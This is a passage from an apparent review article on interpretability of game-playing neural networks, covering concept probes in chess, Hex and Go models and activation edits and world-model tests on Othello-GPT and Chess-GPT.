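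Lovering and colleagues also tested whether the program could use the concepts. For each shape that helps a player connect, they built 100 boards on which the program would lose unless it answered the opponent's move correctly. By the end of training, the program could use all of these shapes to win.

It did worse on dead cells, which are empty cells that cannot affect the result, whoever fills them. In a quarter of these tests it played moves that made no difference to the game. It may nevertheless recognise dead cells. AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so a wasted move in a won position carries no penalty. A behavioural test is therefore much easier to interpret if the wrong move loses.

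The program's play began to improve before the probes did. Lovering and colleagues think that the search finds the right replies first, and the network then learns to encode the concepts as it is trained to imitate the search. If so, good play by the full program does not establish that its network encodes a concept. The layer where probes worked best depended on how urgent the concept was. It was among the last layers when completing a bridge would win the game at once, and in the middle of the network when the bridge was only useful for later.

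Probe results and play both improved over training, but this is not evidence that one depends on the other. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the program misplays a bridge on the same boards where its network fails to encode one. They also acknowledge that in all their tests for different shapes, the program could be responding to the opponent being about to complete a chain.

### Go: labels from human comments

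Many of the concepts that Go players use are hard to write as a formula, so *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) took its labels from human comments. Its dataset has 9,524 games on the full-size board, with 458,182 comments by volunteers who had reviewed the games for weaker players. For each of 30 common Go terms, the label was whether the comment on a position contained the term. For comparison, the paper also used hand-written rules to detect four patterns on the board, such as a wall, defined as four adjacent stones of one colour in a row.

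They probed two networks, one trained to imitate human moves and the other from the self-taught program ELF OpenGo. They scored each probe by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the probe gives a higher output to a random position with the label than to a random position without it. Guessing scores 0.5. Probes for the patterns averaged 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo, while probes for the words averaged only 0.68 and 0.70. Patterns were easiest to predict from early layers and words from later ones.

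Most of the gap probably comes from the labels. Reviewers often leave out what both players can see, and sometimes mention things that did not happen in the game. A label therefore records whether the reviewer wrote about a wall, not whether there was one. Words with an everyday meaning, such as "up", were among the hardest to predict.

Tomlin and colleagues included 60 control words that are not Go terms. The Go terms were significantly easier to predict than the control words, and also easier to predict from the trained imitation network than from one with random weights. But some control words were also easy to predict. "Opponents" scored 0.85 and 0.89, which Tomlin and colleagues attributed to a correlation with certain Go concepts.

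The two networks' scores for individual words had a correlation of 0.97, although one network plays at amateur strength and the other is superhuman. Both may have learned the same concepts, or some words may be easy to predict from almost any description of the board. "Fuseki", the term for the opening, scored about 0.85 in both networks, but counting the stones on the board would also predict it well. Comments provide useful labels for concepts that nobody can define, but for any particular word they are much weaker evidence than a rule.

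### Stockfish's own network

Stockfish switched to a neural network in 2020 but kept the handwritten formula for a while, so researchers could compare the two on the same positions. In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2023) made this comparison on 100,000 positions with Stockfish 14.1. The best weighted sum of the formula's terms explained less than half of the variance in the network's evaluations.

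They also trained probes on the network's input and on its first hidden layer. Every concept was easier to predict from the hidden layer, but the improvement varied widely. The score for "winnable", a term that lowers the evaluation in endgames that are hard to win, was more than four times as high as on the input. The score for space hardly changed, and the score for king safety was low.

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network does evaluate king safety, but differently from the formula and better. They looked at positions where the two disagreed about which side had a clear advantage, and found that the formula often exaggerated the danger from a rook or queen that could attack the king immediately. The network's evaluation of such attacks was more realistic.

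This is plausible, especially since the network immediately made Stockfish about 80 Elo points stronger. But Pálsson and Björnsson reached this conclusion by inspecting positions by hand, and they have no formula for the network's version of king safety to test with a probe. A low score here is at least a reason to doubt Stockfish's formula as well as the network. Sandmann and colleagues still chose Stockfish 8's terms for their work on Leela, partly to keep their results comparable with those for AlphaZero.

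Stockfish's network has no policy output, yet it detects forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote without any search. Pálsson and Björnsson therefore also question part of McGrath and colleagues' explanation for AlphaZero's apparent look-ahead. McGrath and colleagues had suggested that AlphaZero's network learned to anticipate moves because its policy was trained to predict the result of a search. The Stockfish result shows that learning a policy is not necessary for this ability, though it may still have contributed to it in AlphaZero.

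### Why a low score may be wrong

McGrath and colleagues note that no r² value between 0 and 1 is a threshold above which a network represents a concept. They rely on comparisons instead, and treat a sharp rise in r² from one layer or training step to the next as stronger evidence than a high score alone. They also recommend studying the positions where a probe fails, as they did with the queen captures, because these may suggest a better definition of the concept.

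A composite concept can score poorly even if the network encodes all its parts. Stockfish's threats term combines which threats exist with how much each is worth, and AlphaZero may weigh the same threats differently. Simpler concepts, such as whether the queen can be captured, scored much higher.

The sparsity penalty can also lower a score. Suppose one group of 64 activations marks the square on which a queen can be captured. A complete probe would need a weight for each square, but the penalty may leave weights only for squares where queens are often captured. The probe would then miss captures elsewhere, even though the network encodes them all. McGrath and colleagues suspect that the penalty is one reason concepts involving pawns scored poorly, since there are usually more pawns on the board than any other type of piece.

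The penalty can even affect when a concept seems to emerge. With the penalty, the difference between the two sides' piece counts becomes predictable only after training, although a probe without it could compute the difference exactly from the input by subtracting one sum from another. McGrath and colleagues take this to mean that the trained network encodes the difference compactly, in a few activations. Their interpretation is reasonable, but it concerns only the form of the information, which the input already contained.

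A linear probe may also miss information that the network encodes nonlinearly. In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents* (2024), Pálsson and Björnsson trained a network to compress a chess position into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. The reconstruction was almost perfect, so the 32 numbers must have encoded nearly the whole board. Yet as training went on, a linear probe on them became worse at telling whether White had a queen. A probe with two hidden layers was much more accurate. The concepts that fade in AlphaZero's later layers could be a similar case.

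### Why a high score may not be enough

The network may encode something that tends to occur with the concept rather than the concept itself. In human games, a threat of mate often comes with an exposed king and several attackers nearby, so a probe for mate threats might still be accurate on a network that encoded only the exposed king. Testing on new positions from the same archive doesn't rule this out, because the same features occur together there.

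The rules of chess make it possible to construct positions that test whether a probe detects mate threats or only how exposed the king is. A king behind three unmoved pawns is well sheltered but can still be mated by a rook on the back row, and many exposed kings face no immediate mate. A probe that detects mate threats should classify both kinds of position correctly.

Some concepts are too closely connected to separate like this. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king. If the queen moves off the line of attack to avoid capture, the king is in check. Changing one concept in this position therefore changes the other.

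Even if the probe has found the right concept, the network may not use it much. Pálsson and Björnsson tested this by training new versions of Stockfish 15.1's network without any positions that contained a given concept. Each version played 9,000 games against a version trained on all the data, and the researchers used the loss in playing strength as a measure of the concept's importance.

| Positions removed from training | Loss in Elo points |
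|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 ± 3.8 |
| Only one side has two bishops | 21.7 ± 3.6 |
| Only one side has two rooks | 11.7 ± 3.4 |
| Only one side has two knights | 10.0 ± 3.8 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 ± 3.3 |
| Exactly five pawns stand on dark squares | 1.8 ± 3.3 |

The accuracy of linear probes on the normal network had a correlation of 0.69 with these losses. Probes for the pair of bishops and the pair of knights were almost equally accurate, although the bishops mattered about twice as much. Subtracting the accuracy on an untrained network lowered the correlation to 0.64, while subtracting the accuracy on the network that had never seen the concept raised it to 0.83, or to 0.92 with the more complex probe.

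With only six concepts, these correlations are very rough. Removing positions may also have deprived the network of other useful knowledge, as Pálsson and Björnsson acknowledge. Still, the two pairs illustrate why a researcher should not rank concepts by how well a probe predicts them.

Few researchers have the resources to retrain a large network for every concept. Editing the network's activations is a less demanding way to test whether it uses a concept. McGrath and colleagues mention this option but warn that an edit may produce activations unlike any that arise from a real position, in which case the later layers' output may be meaningless.

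## Editing the board inside Othello-GPT and checking the moves against the rules

To test whether Othello-GPT uses the board that a probe reads from its activations, researchers change the activations until the probe reads a different board, but leave the input moves unchanged. They then check whether the predicted moves are legal on the new board. This check also helps address McGrath and colleagues' worry that an edit may produce meaningless activations, because such activations are unlikely to produce exactly the set of legal moves.

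### What the rules require after an edit

At the start of a game, White has discs on d4 and e5, Black has discs on d5 and e4, and Black is to move. Suppose a researcher edits d4 from white to black.

| Black's move | On the real board | On the edited board |
|---|---|---|
| c4 | legal, flips d4 | illegal |
| d3 | legal, flips d4 | illegal |
| e6 | legal, flips e5 | legal, flips e5 |
| f5 | legal, flips e5 | legal, flips e5 |
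| f6 | illegal | legal, flips e5 |

If the model uses the edited board, c4 and d3 must disappear from its predictions and f6 must appear. The appearance of f6 is the better evidence, because a crude edit might suppress moves next to d4 without changing any representation of the board, but it would be unlikely to add a move on the far side of e5.

Othello-GPT needs at least one move as input, so the tests use later positions. No legal game leads to the edited board in the example, and this feature also matters in the tests. A real game has four discs on the board only at the start, when each side has two.

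### Li and colleagues' probes and edits

Li and colleagues first checked that Othello-GPT had not memorised games. They trained a version on data that excluded one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This version's top prediction was illegal only 0.02 percent of the time, compared with 0.01 percent for the normal model.

Probes were then trained to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would be wrong 47 percent of the time. The best linear probe was wrong 20.4 percent of the time, not much better than the 26.7 percent on a network with random weights. A nonlinear probe was wrong just 1.7 percent of the time on the seventh of the model's eight layers.

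The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the nonlinear probe may itself have computed the board. The probe's error rate on the random network never fell below 25 percent, which partly addresses this concern.

To edit the board, Li and colleagues chose a target board B′ that differed from the real one in a single disc. They repeatedly adjusted the activations x by

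x′ = x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x,

where p(x) is the probe's output, L measures how far that output is from B′, and α sets the size of each step. The steps move the activations toward values from which the probe reads the target board. The probe and the model's weights stay fixed.

Editing a single layer was not enough. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on c4 in one layer, but in the next layer the probe's output went back to the original colour. Later layers also draw on the activations for earlier moves, which still reflect the real board. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit in every layer from the fourth to the last, always at the most recent move.

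The experiment tested 1,000 edits whose target board can arise in a legal game and 1,000 whose target board cannot. If the target board had N legal moves, the error count was the number of illegal moves among the model's N most probable moves plus the number of legal moves left out. Without an edit, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. Editing reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06. Errors come in pairs, because each illegal move among the N takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.12 therefore means that at least 94 percent of the edits to reachable boards produced no errors.

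The unreachable boards make it hard to argue that the model only stores statistics about which moves tend to follow which sequences, because no sequence leads to these boards. However, each target board differed from a reachable board by only one disc, so the targets were far from arbitrary.

Li and colleagues also used edits to explain single predictions, changing each disc in turn and recording how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the model trained on random games, the discs that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal, which anyone can check against the rules. In the model trained on championship games, many other discs mattered too. This is plausible for a model that imitates strategic play, but nobody can confirm it from the rules.

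### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used the same model but labeled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. With these labels, a linear probe was up to 99.6 percent accurate, compared with 75 percent with the labels black, white and empty.

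Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. A linear probe can read m or t if each has its own direction, but it can't multiply them to get the disc's color. A nonlinear probe can, which is why it succeeded with the original black and white labels.

The 75 percent is also less impressive than it sounds. Li and colleagues note that a linear function of the moves can determine whether a square is occupied. About 53 percent of squares in their data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76 percent of the time. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing every probe score with the score achievable from simple features of the input.

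The new labels also made the edit much simpler. Nanda and colleagues took the linear probe's direction for the desired state of a square and added a multiple of it to the activations in each layer. This needs no gradient steps and works at least as well, measured by the same count of errors.

| Edit | No edit | Gradient-based edit | Adding a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
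| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Erasing a disc is a demanding test because discs never leave the board in Othello. The input still contains the move that placed the disc, so the edited board always contradicts the input.

Two other findings support the relabelling. Some of the model's attention heads attend only to moves by the player whose turn it is, and others only to the opponent's moves. The linear code for the board also seems to be the only one. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the probe's directions from the activations after one layer and trained a new linear probe on what was left. Probe accuracy fell from 99.4 percent to 33 percent, no better than guessing among three labels. A nonlinear copy could still exist, but these results can be explained without one.

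Both sets of labels describe the same board, and a program can convert one to the other without error. The labels Li and colleagues used were therefore correct, but they made a linear code look nonlinear. A perfect reference guarantees that a label is true, but not that the network represents the position in those terms. A poor probe score may therefore be a reason to try other labels before looking for a more complicated code. In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the natural choice, since the rules of Othello treat both players alike. Nanda and colleagues take this result as a warning about projecting human preconceptions onto a model.

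### Chess-GPT

According to Karvonen, the same methods worked poorly on the Othello-GPT trained on championship games, and he suspected that its dataset of about 130,000 games was too small. His Chess-GPT was trained on about 120 times as many human games. He again labelled pieces as "mine" or "yours" and used linear probes to identify the contents of each square. The probes were 99.6 percent accurate on the larger of his two models, a 16-layer network, and 74.7 percent accurate on the same network with random weights.

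Karvonen's edit removes the piece that the model is about to move. He tested it in 5,000 positions and sampled five moves from the model each time.

| 16-layer Chess-GPT | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| With the edit | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The large rise from 40.5 to 92.0 percent overstates how well the model represents the new board. Most legal moves by other pieces are legal on both boards, so a model that only stopped moving the removed piece would also score well. Better evidence comes from moves that are legal only once the piece is gone, such as the queen's move from d3 to c2 after the pawn on c2 is removed. The two percentages in the bottom row imply that at least 6.6 percent of the moves were of this kind, so the edit sometimes opened a square as well as suppressing the piece.

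Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, repeated this kind of edit on a much larger scale, with a 12-layer chess model of their own and nearly 500,000 interventions. They measured the total probability that the model gave to legal continuations. On the board without the piece, the average rose from 0.41 to 0.888 with the edit. (Their abstract calls this an 88 percent success rate, but it is an average probability, not the share of edits that worked.)

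As a control, editing with a random vector of the same length as the probe's vector left the model's top prediction unchanged 98.75 percent of the time, compared with 0.05 percent for the probe's vector. The effect therefore depends on the direction of the edit, not just its size.

Davis and colleagues also moved two pieces at once. After 1.e4 d5, their model gave a 75.8 percent probability to moving the pawn on e4, which can capture on d5. They edited the activations so that Black's pawns stood on d7 and e5 instead of e7 and d5. In the edited position, the pawn on e4 has nothing to capture and cannot advance. The model gave almost no probability to moving it and favored moving the pawn on d2.

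### Player skill

Because Chess-GPT learned from games between people, researchers can also probe it for information that is not on the board, such as a player's skill. Karvonen trained a probe to tell whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050, and it was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent on a network with random weights. It makes sense for the model to estimate skill, since weak and strong players tend to choose different moves.

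Karvonen then averaged the model's activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players. He added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations and tested the effect in games against Stockfish at its lowest level, which he puts at about 1300 Elo. From the normal starting position, the 16-layer model's score rose only from 69.6 to 72.3 percent. Subtracting the difference instead reduced the score to 11.9 percent.

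The score rose much more in games that began with 20 random moves, from 16.7 to 43.2 percent. Karvonen argues that the model treats random moves as a sign of weak players and imitates such players. His skill probe supports this, classifying 99.4 percent of these games as low-skill.

The rules cannot be used to check this edit, because they don't determine how a player rated 2050 would move. Karvonen used results against an engine instead. Those results show that the vector affects playing strength, which is weaker evidence than a check against moves that must appear or vanish. For instance, the vector might change how much weight the model gives to an unusual position without encoding a rating.

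### Where edits fail

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer of Othello-GPT at a time. They took two possible next moves in a position, gave the model one, and edited its activations to match the board after the other. If the edit worked, the model's predictions should resemble those it makes when given the other move. Edits mostly worked in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect, although probes read the board from those layers with 99.5 percent accuracy.

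Karvonen found a similar pattern in his 8-layer Chess-GPT. When he edited a single layer, the share of legal moves was highest for the fifth layer, at 85.5 percent. Editing the last layer gave 42.5 percent, barely above the 41.0 percent without an edit, and editing the first layer lowered the share to 7.7 percent.

Li and colleagues plausibly suggest that the model's representation of the board is not yet reliable in early layers, and that too little computation remains in late layers to work out new moves from it. A failed edit in a late layer therefore does not rule out that the model used the board several layers earlier.

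The same point applies to a one-layer Othello model trained by Hazineh and colleagues, which made legal moves about 95 percent of the time. A linear probe could read the board from the model fairly well, but editing that board did not change the moves as expected. The researchers conclude that the model does not use the board, which may be too strong. Only the output step follows the single layer, so an edit there could fail for the same reason as one in the last layer of a deeper model. A four-layer model did respond to edits.

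Results for late positions conflict. Hazineh and colleagues suspect that the model stops relying on the board near the end of the game. Nanda and colleagues found some support for this, because the model often identified the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. But their edits after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The results may differ because Nanda and colleagues edited many layers, while Hazineh and colleagues edited only one. The unedited model also becomes less reliable late in the game. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that by move 58 it gives illegal moves a total probability of 7.1 percent.

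Edits can also change more than the researcher intended. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) describes an edit of the disc on a1 that should have left the legal moves unchanged, but the model then gave a low probability to b4, a legal move. The probe's directions for a1 and b2 overlapped, so the edit also flipped b2, and the prediction was correct for the board with both discs flipped. Baldwin could not tell whether the overlap comes from the model or from the probe, which may have learned that b2 is a clue to a1. When Karvonen removed a pawn in Chess-GPT, the other pawns also became harder to read.

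In another experiment, Baldwin trained a model on games in which each player preferred moves near one corner. A probe identified the preferred corner with up to 99 percent accuracy. But a similar probe reached 93 percent on a model that had never seen such games, because a player's discs gather near the preferred corner, so a probe can identify the corner from the board position. Editing the model's activations along the probe's direction could change the most probable move, but it never fully reversed the preference and also disturbed the model's representation of the board.

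Choosing the strength of an edit is also difficult, because a vector that is too small has no effect and one that is too large makes the model produce nonsense. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that in a chess model the strength should fall exponentially as the input gets longer. Karvonen got his 92 percent with one fixed strength. When he searched for a suitable strength for each move, he found one that produced a legal move in about 98 percent of cases. The higher figure is an upper bound, because the search uses the rules both to pick the strength and to judge the result.

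### Different descriptions that pass the same test

Nanda and colleagues' linear probe has 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, show that these have a common structure. Their probe learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each state, and turns the activations into a table of numbers B. The score for a state on a square is

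rᵀBf.

Flipping a disc involves swapping the part of B that pairs its square with the old state for one that pairs it with the new state, then converting the change back into activations. With 52 numbers per square and 2 per state, the probe was 99 percent accurate and had 43 percent fewer parameters than the linear probe.

The square vectors also reflect the geometry of the board, which Othello-GPT never receives. About 60 percent of the vectors closest to a square's vector belong to its neighbours on the board. The share was much lower when Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations with random directions for each square and state.

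Edits with this probe had almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once, but so did edits with ordinary linear directions. Lee and colleagues tried a range of edit strengths on every test case, so these results too are closer to an upper bound. The results support both descriptions and do not show which is closer to how the model works. Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT represents squares and colours separately.

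*MetaOthello* (2026) trained models on several variants of Othello at once and edited boards from one variant with a probe trained on another. These edits worked nearly as well as those with the matching probe, even where the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. This is another reason to interpret successful edits cautiously, since an edit can succeed with a direction that only roughly matches the one the model uses.

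An editable board does not show that a model knows the rules, which takes other tests. Editable boards may also not be typical of models whose board a probe can read. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained the same architecture on standard Othello and three simpler variants. Probes could read the board in all of them, but each simplification made edits along the probes' directions less effective. In one variant, discs never flip and every game fills the same chequerboard pattern in a different order. A disc's colour then follows from its square, so a probe can be accurate without the model tracking colours. But edits also worked much less well in a variant where the legal moves still depend on the whole board. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that a model forms an editable board only if predicting the next move encourages it to compress the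 game's history into one, and standard Othello may do this unusually well.

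## Checking the rules and mechanisms a model has learned, not only its board

A model can play legal moves, and a probe can read the board from its activations, even if the model has no coherent grasp of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000, until the board is full. The only illegal move is choosing a full column. A program that always gives every column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99 percent of positions.

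Looking one move ahead fails here because two very different boards can allow the same next moves. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about systems with a finite number of states, implies that some sequence of moves is legal from one board but not the other. That sequence may be long, so a test has to follow the game for many moves.

### Two routes to the same board

The compression test by Vafa and colleagues uses two different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. They sample 30 continuations from the model after one sequence, using only moves with a probability above 1 percent. The test counts a failure if any move in these continuations has a probability of 1 percent or less when the continuation follows the other sequence.

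Their distinction test compares two different boards using continuations that are possible from only one of them. Precision is the share of the model's distinguishing continuations that are correct under the rules, and recall is the share of the correct ones that the model recognises. The table gives the results for Li and colleagues' two Othello-GPT models and an untrained one.

| Training data | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall |
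|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also tested the models with detours. As a model played out a game, they sometimes replaced its move with a random legal one, then checked whether the whole game was legal. Without detours, both trained models produced only legal games. With a 1 percent chance of a detour at each move, only 66 percent of games from the model trained on championship games were legal, and with a 10 percent chance, only 5 percent were. At 1 percent, fewer than half of the games contain any detour, so a single detour usually caused an illegal move later. The model trained on random games produced at least 96 percent legal games in every condition, even when the replacement was the legal move to which it assigned the lowest probability.

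The championship model's score of zero for compression probably overstates its incoherence. The model learned to imitate good players, so it may give a bad move less than 1 percent probability even if it represents the move as legal. The order of moves may also carry information about who is playing, as Karvonen's work on player skill suggests. The test boards also came from random games, which differ greatly from championship play. The detour results are stronger evidence of incoherence because they count only illegal moves.

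*Large language models learn to represent the world*, a summary of Li and colleagues' work, reports a nonlinear probe error rate of about 12 percent for the championship model, more than twice the rate for the model trained on random games. The championship model is therefore not strictly an example of a nearly perfect board without a coherent game. A better example is a model that Vafa and colleagues trained on random walks through the streets of Manhattan. A probe identified the current intersection 99 percent of the time and almost all of the model's turns were legal, but the model scored only 0.50 for compression, compared with 1.00 when the test looked just one turn ahead.

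### Kind of data or amount of data

Vafa and colleagues conclude that models trained on random data recover more structure than models trained on real games or taxi routes. This is plausible because random games reach many positions that good players avoid. But Li and colleagues' random dataset is also about 150 times larger than their championship dataset, which could also explain the difference for games.

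Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on different amounts of championship and random game data. With 20,000 games, the models' top move was illegal 5 to 20 percent of the time for championship games and 24 to 42 percent for random ones. With all the data, the error rates fell to 3 to 14 percent for championship games and below 0.1 percent for random ones. The comparison is loose because each model was tested on the kind of game it was trained on. Still, it supports Karvonen's suspicion that the championship model was trained on too few games.

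The models did worse when they had to produce two moves in a row. Even with all the data, the error rate was 22 to 37 percent for championship games and 3 to 6 percent for random ones.

Yuan and Søgaard nevertheless consider their results stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. They fitted linear maps between the last-layer activations of different models and found that the mapped activations were similar, with average cosine similarities of 0.69 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction). But for this comparison they used models trained on only 20,000 games. In random games, these models' top moves were illegal 27 to 38 percent of the time, so what they shared was not an accurate model of Othello. Two models can also agree because they learned the same shortcuts. The comparison doesn't check the models against the rules, and Yuan and Søgaard did not run the compression or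 detour tests.

### Does the board help with a new task?

A model that has learned the board should be able to use it to learn something else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test this by randomly assigning 0 or 1 to each board. They train the model further on 100 labelled move sequences, record its predictions for others, and repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. If the model relies on the board, its predictions should be the same for two sequences that lead to the same board and unrelated for sequences that lead to different boards. They score each property from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one.

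Unlike a linear probe's accuracy, these scores do not depend on whether the researcher labels discs by colour or as "mine" and "yours".

Vafa and colleagues' transformer scored no better after training on Othello than an untrained copy did. It scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, against the copy's 0.71, and 0.62 for separating different boards, against 0.84. It was worst at separating boards that have the same legal moves, where it scored 0.46. They infer that the model tends to generalise from the set of legal moves rather than from the full board. When they trained another model to output the board, the boards it got wrong often still had the correct legal moves.

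The transformer may still represent the rest of the board. In the same paper, training on Othello raised its accuracy from 75 to 96 percent at telling which colour has more discs, and from 86 to 97 percent at telling which half of the board has more black discs. The legal moves alone don't determine either answer.

The random labels may also be an unfair test. A network that encodes the board linearly would produce similar outputs for similar boards, which would lower its score for separating them. All the test sequences came from different orders of play leading to a single ten-move position, so many of the boards were probably similar.

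### One neuron's rule

Tests of a model's output don't show how it computes the board. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) examined single neurons in the Othello-GPT trained on random games. Each of its eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, has 2,048 neurons. A neuron computes one number from the activations and, when active, adds a fixed vector back to them.

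Neuron 421 in layer 1 marks b4, c4 and d4 as "yours" if a4 was just played and b4 and c4 are both occupied. This is correct if the move flanked discs on b4 and c4 between a4 and a disc on d4. All three discs then belong to the player who just moved, who is the opponent of whoever moves next.

The check on b4 uses another neuron, neuron 377 in layer 0. Attention heads in the same layer pass on whether b4 appears earlier in the list of moves. If it does not, neuron 377 activates and suppresses neuron 421.

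But neuron 421 ignores the colours of the discs. It is also active when b4 or c4 should remain "mine", and later layers then have to correct the board. Its rule also doesn't apply to the same arrangement one row up, which the model has to handle another way.

Lin and colleagues found similar specialisation in how the model chooses moves. They counted 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, such as an opposing disc next to an empty square with one of the player's own discs behind it. For 75 percent of these patterns, a neuron in layers 4 to 6 almost perfectly detected a group of patterns that included this one and all made the same move legal.

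They also switched off such neurons in layers 3 to 6. This reduced the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 percentage points on average and barely affected other moves, which suggests that several neurons support each move. In the last layer, switching off a pattern neuron instead raised the move's probability by an average of 15 points. These neurons may help even out the probabilities, since all legal moves were equally likely in training.

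Their best guess is that Othello-GPT uses many independent rules of thumb, though they can't rule out that it has also learned a single compact algorithm.

### From board facts to rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* automates the search for such rules. It describes each position by 320 yes-or-no facts: whether each square is mine, yours or empty, whether it was just played, and whether its disc was just flipped. It then uses 6,000 games to fit a decision tree for every neuron. For a given position, the tree tests up to four of these facts to predict the neuron's activation.

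Each path through the tree that ends in a high activation becomes part of a written rule. One path might be "c1 is empty, d2 is yours and e3 is mine", which makes c1 a legal move along a diagonal. A neuron may have several such paths, and any one of them is enough to activate it.

In layer 5, the trees reached an R² above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (about 45 percent). The trees fitted better than a sparse weighted sum of the same facts, which makes sense if the neurons respond to combinations of discs.

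A rule can fit well and still miss what matters for the model's moves. To test for this, the researchers replaced the activations of well-fitted neurons in up to seven of the eight layers with the trees' predictions. The model still predicted legal moves accurately. When they set the same neurons to zero or to their average activation, accuracy fell sharply, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore preserve much of the information the model needs from these neurons.

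For a more specific test, the researchers took each of the 60 playable squares and chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose rules matched one pattern and compared positions with only that pattern to positions with only the other.

| Effect on the move's probability | Matching pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
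| Average fall, all squares | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Fell below 10% of its original value, outer 48 squares | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Fell below 1% of its original value, outer 48 squares | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The larger effect for the matching pattern is evidence for the rules. But in about two thirds of cases on the outer squares, the move kept at least a tenth of its probability without the neurons thought to support it. In some positions, a third pattern may also have made the move legal. The researchers conclude that other mechanisms are involved.

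Some rules also need more than four questions. For example, a move that flanks three discs depends on five squares: the empty one, the three opposing discs, and the player's disc at the far end. Other neurons may work only in groups. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* also cites evidence of a separate circuit that carries changes of colour from one move to the next. The 1,135 neurons in layer 5 without a well-fitting tree could belong to any of these cases.

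### Detecting illegal moves

Cao and colleagues asked whether Othello-GPT's activations reveal that a move in its input breaks the rules. They distinguished moves onto an occupied square (such as d4 for Black in the starting position), moves that flank nothing (a1), and moves that would be legal only for the opponent (c5).

They trained linear probes on the layer 5 activations just after a move, using examples that differed only in that move. A probe for legal versus illegal moves was 89 percent accurate, with an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC that Tomlin and colleagues used for their Go probes, and guessing gives 0.5. A second probe, which also had to name the type of mistake, was 78 percent accurate, where guessing would give 25 percent. It did worst on moves to occupied squares, although the rule against them is the simplest of the three.

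These probes need labelled illegal moves. Cao and colleagues also built a detector without such labels, from the distance that the activations z travel between consecutive moves:

d_t = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖, g_t = −(d_t − μ_t) / σ_t.

Here μ_t and σ_t are the average and standard deviation of d_t at the same move number in 2,000 legal games, so g_t is high when a step is unusually short. The detector's score for move t is √2 times the difference between the average g over moves t to t + 3 and the average over the four moves before t. The detector therefore can't score a move until three more have been played.

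The detector's AUROC was about 0.68 for illegal moves overall, 0.76 for moves that flank nothing and 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares. Measuring the distance between sparse autoencoder features instead raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75 with the best of eight designs.

These figures are well above chance but too low for practical use. At one reasonable threshold, the detector on the raw activations caught 66 percent of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32 percent of legal ones. Of 1,000 games Othello-GPT played out, 885 contained no illegal move. (The 7.1 percent mentioned earlier is also a cumulative figure, the probability of an illegal move at any point up to move 58, not just at move 58.) If each of the other 115 games contained one illegal move, the detector would raise roughly 200 false alarms for every illegal move it caught.

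There is also no causal evidence yet that the model uses this information, and Cao and colleagues leave those tests to future work. The signal may reflect surprise rather than a representation of the rules, because an illegal move is always much more surprising than a legal one to a model trained on random legal games. These explanations would be easier to separate in a model trained on championship games, where bad legal moves are surprising too.

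### Two sets of rules in one model

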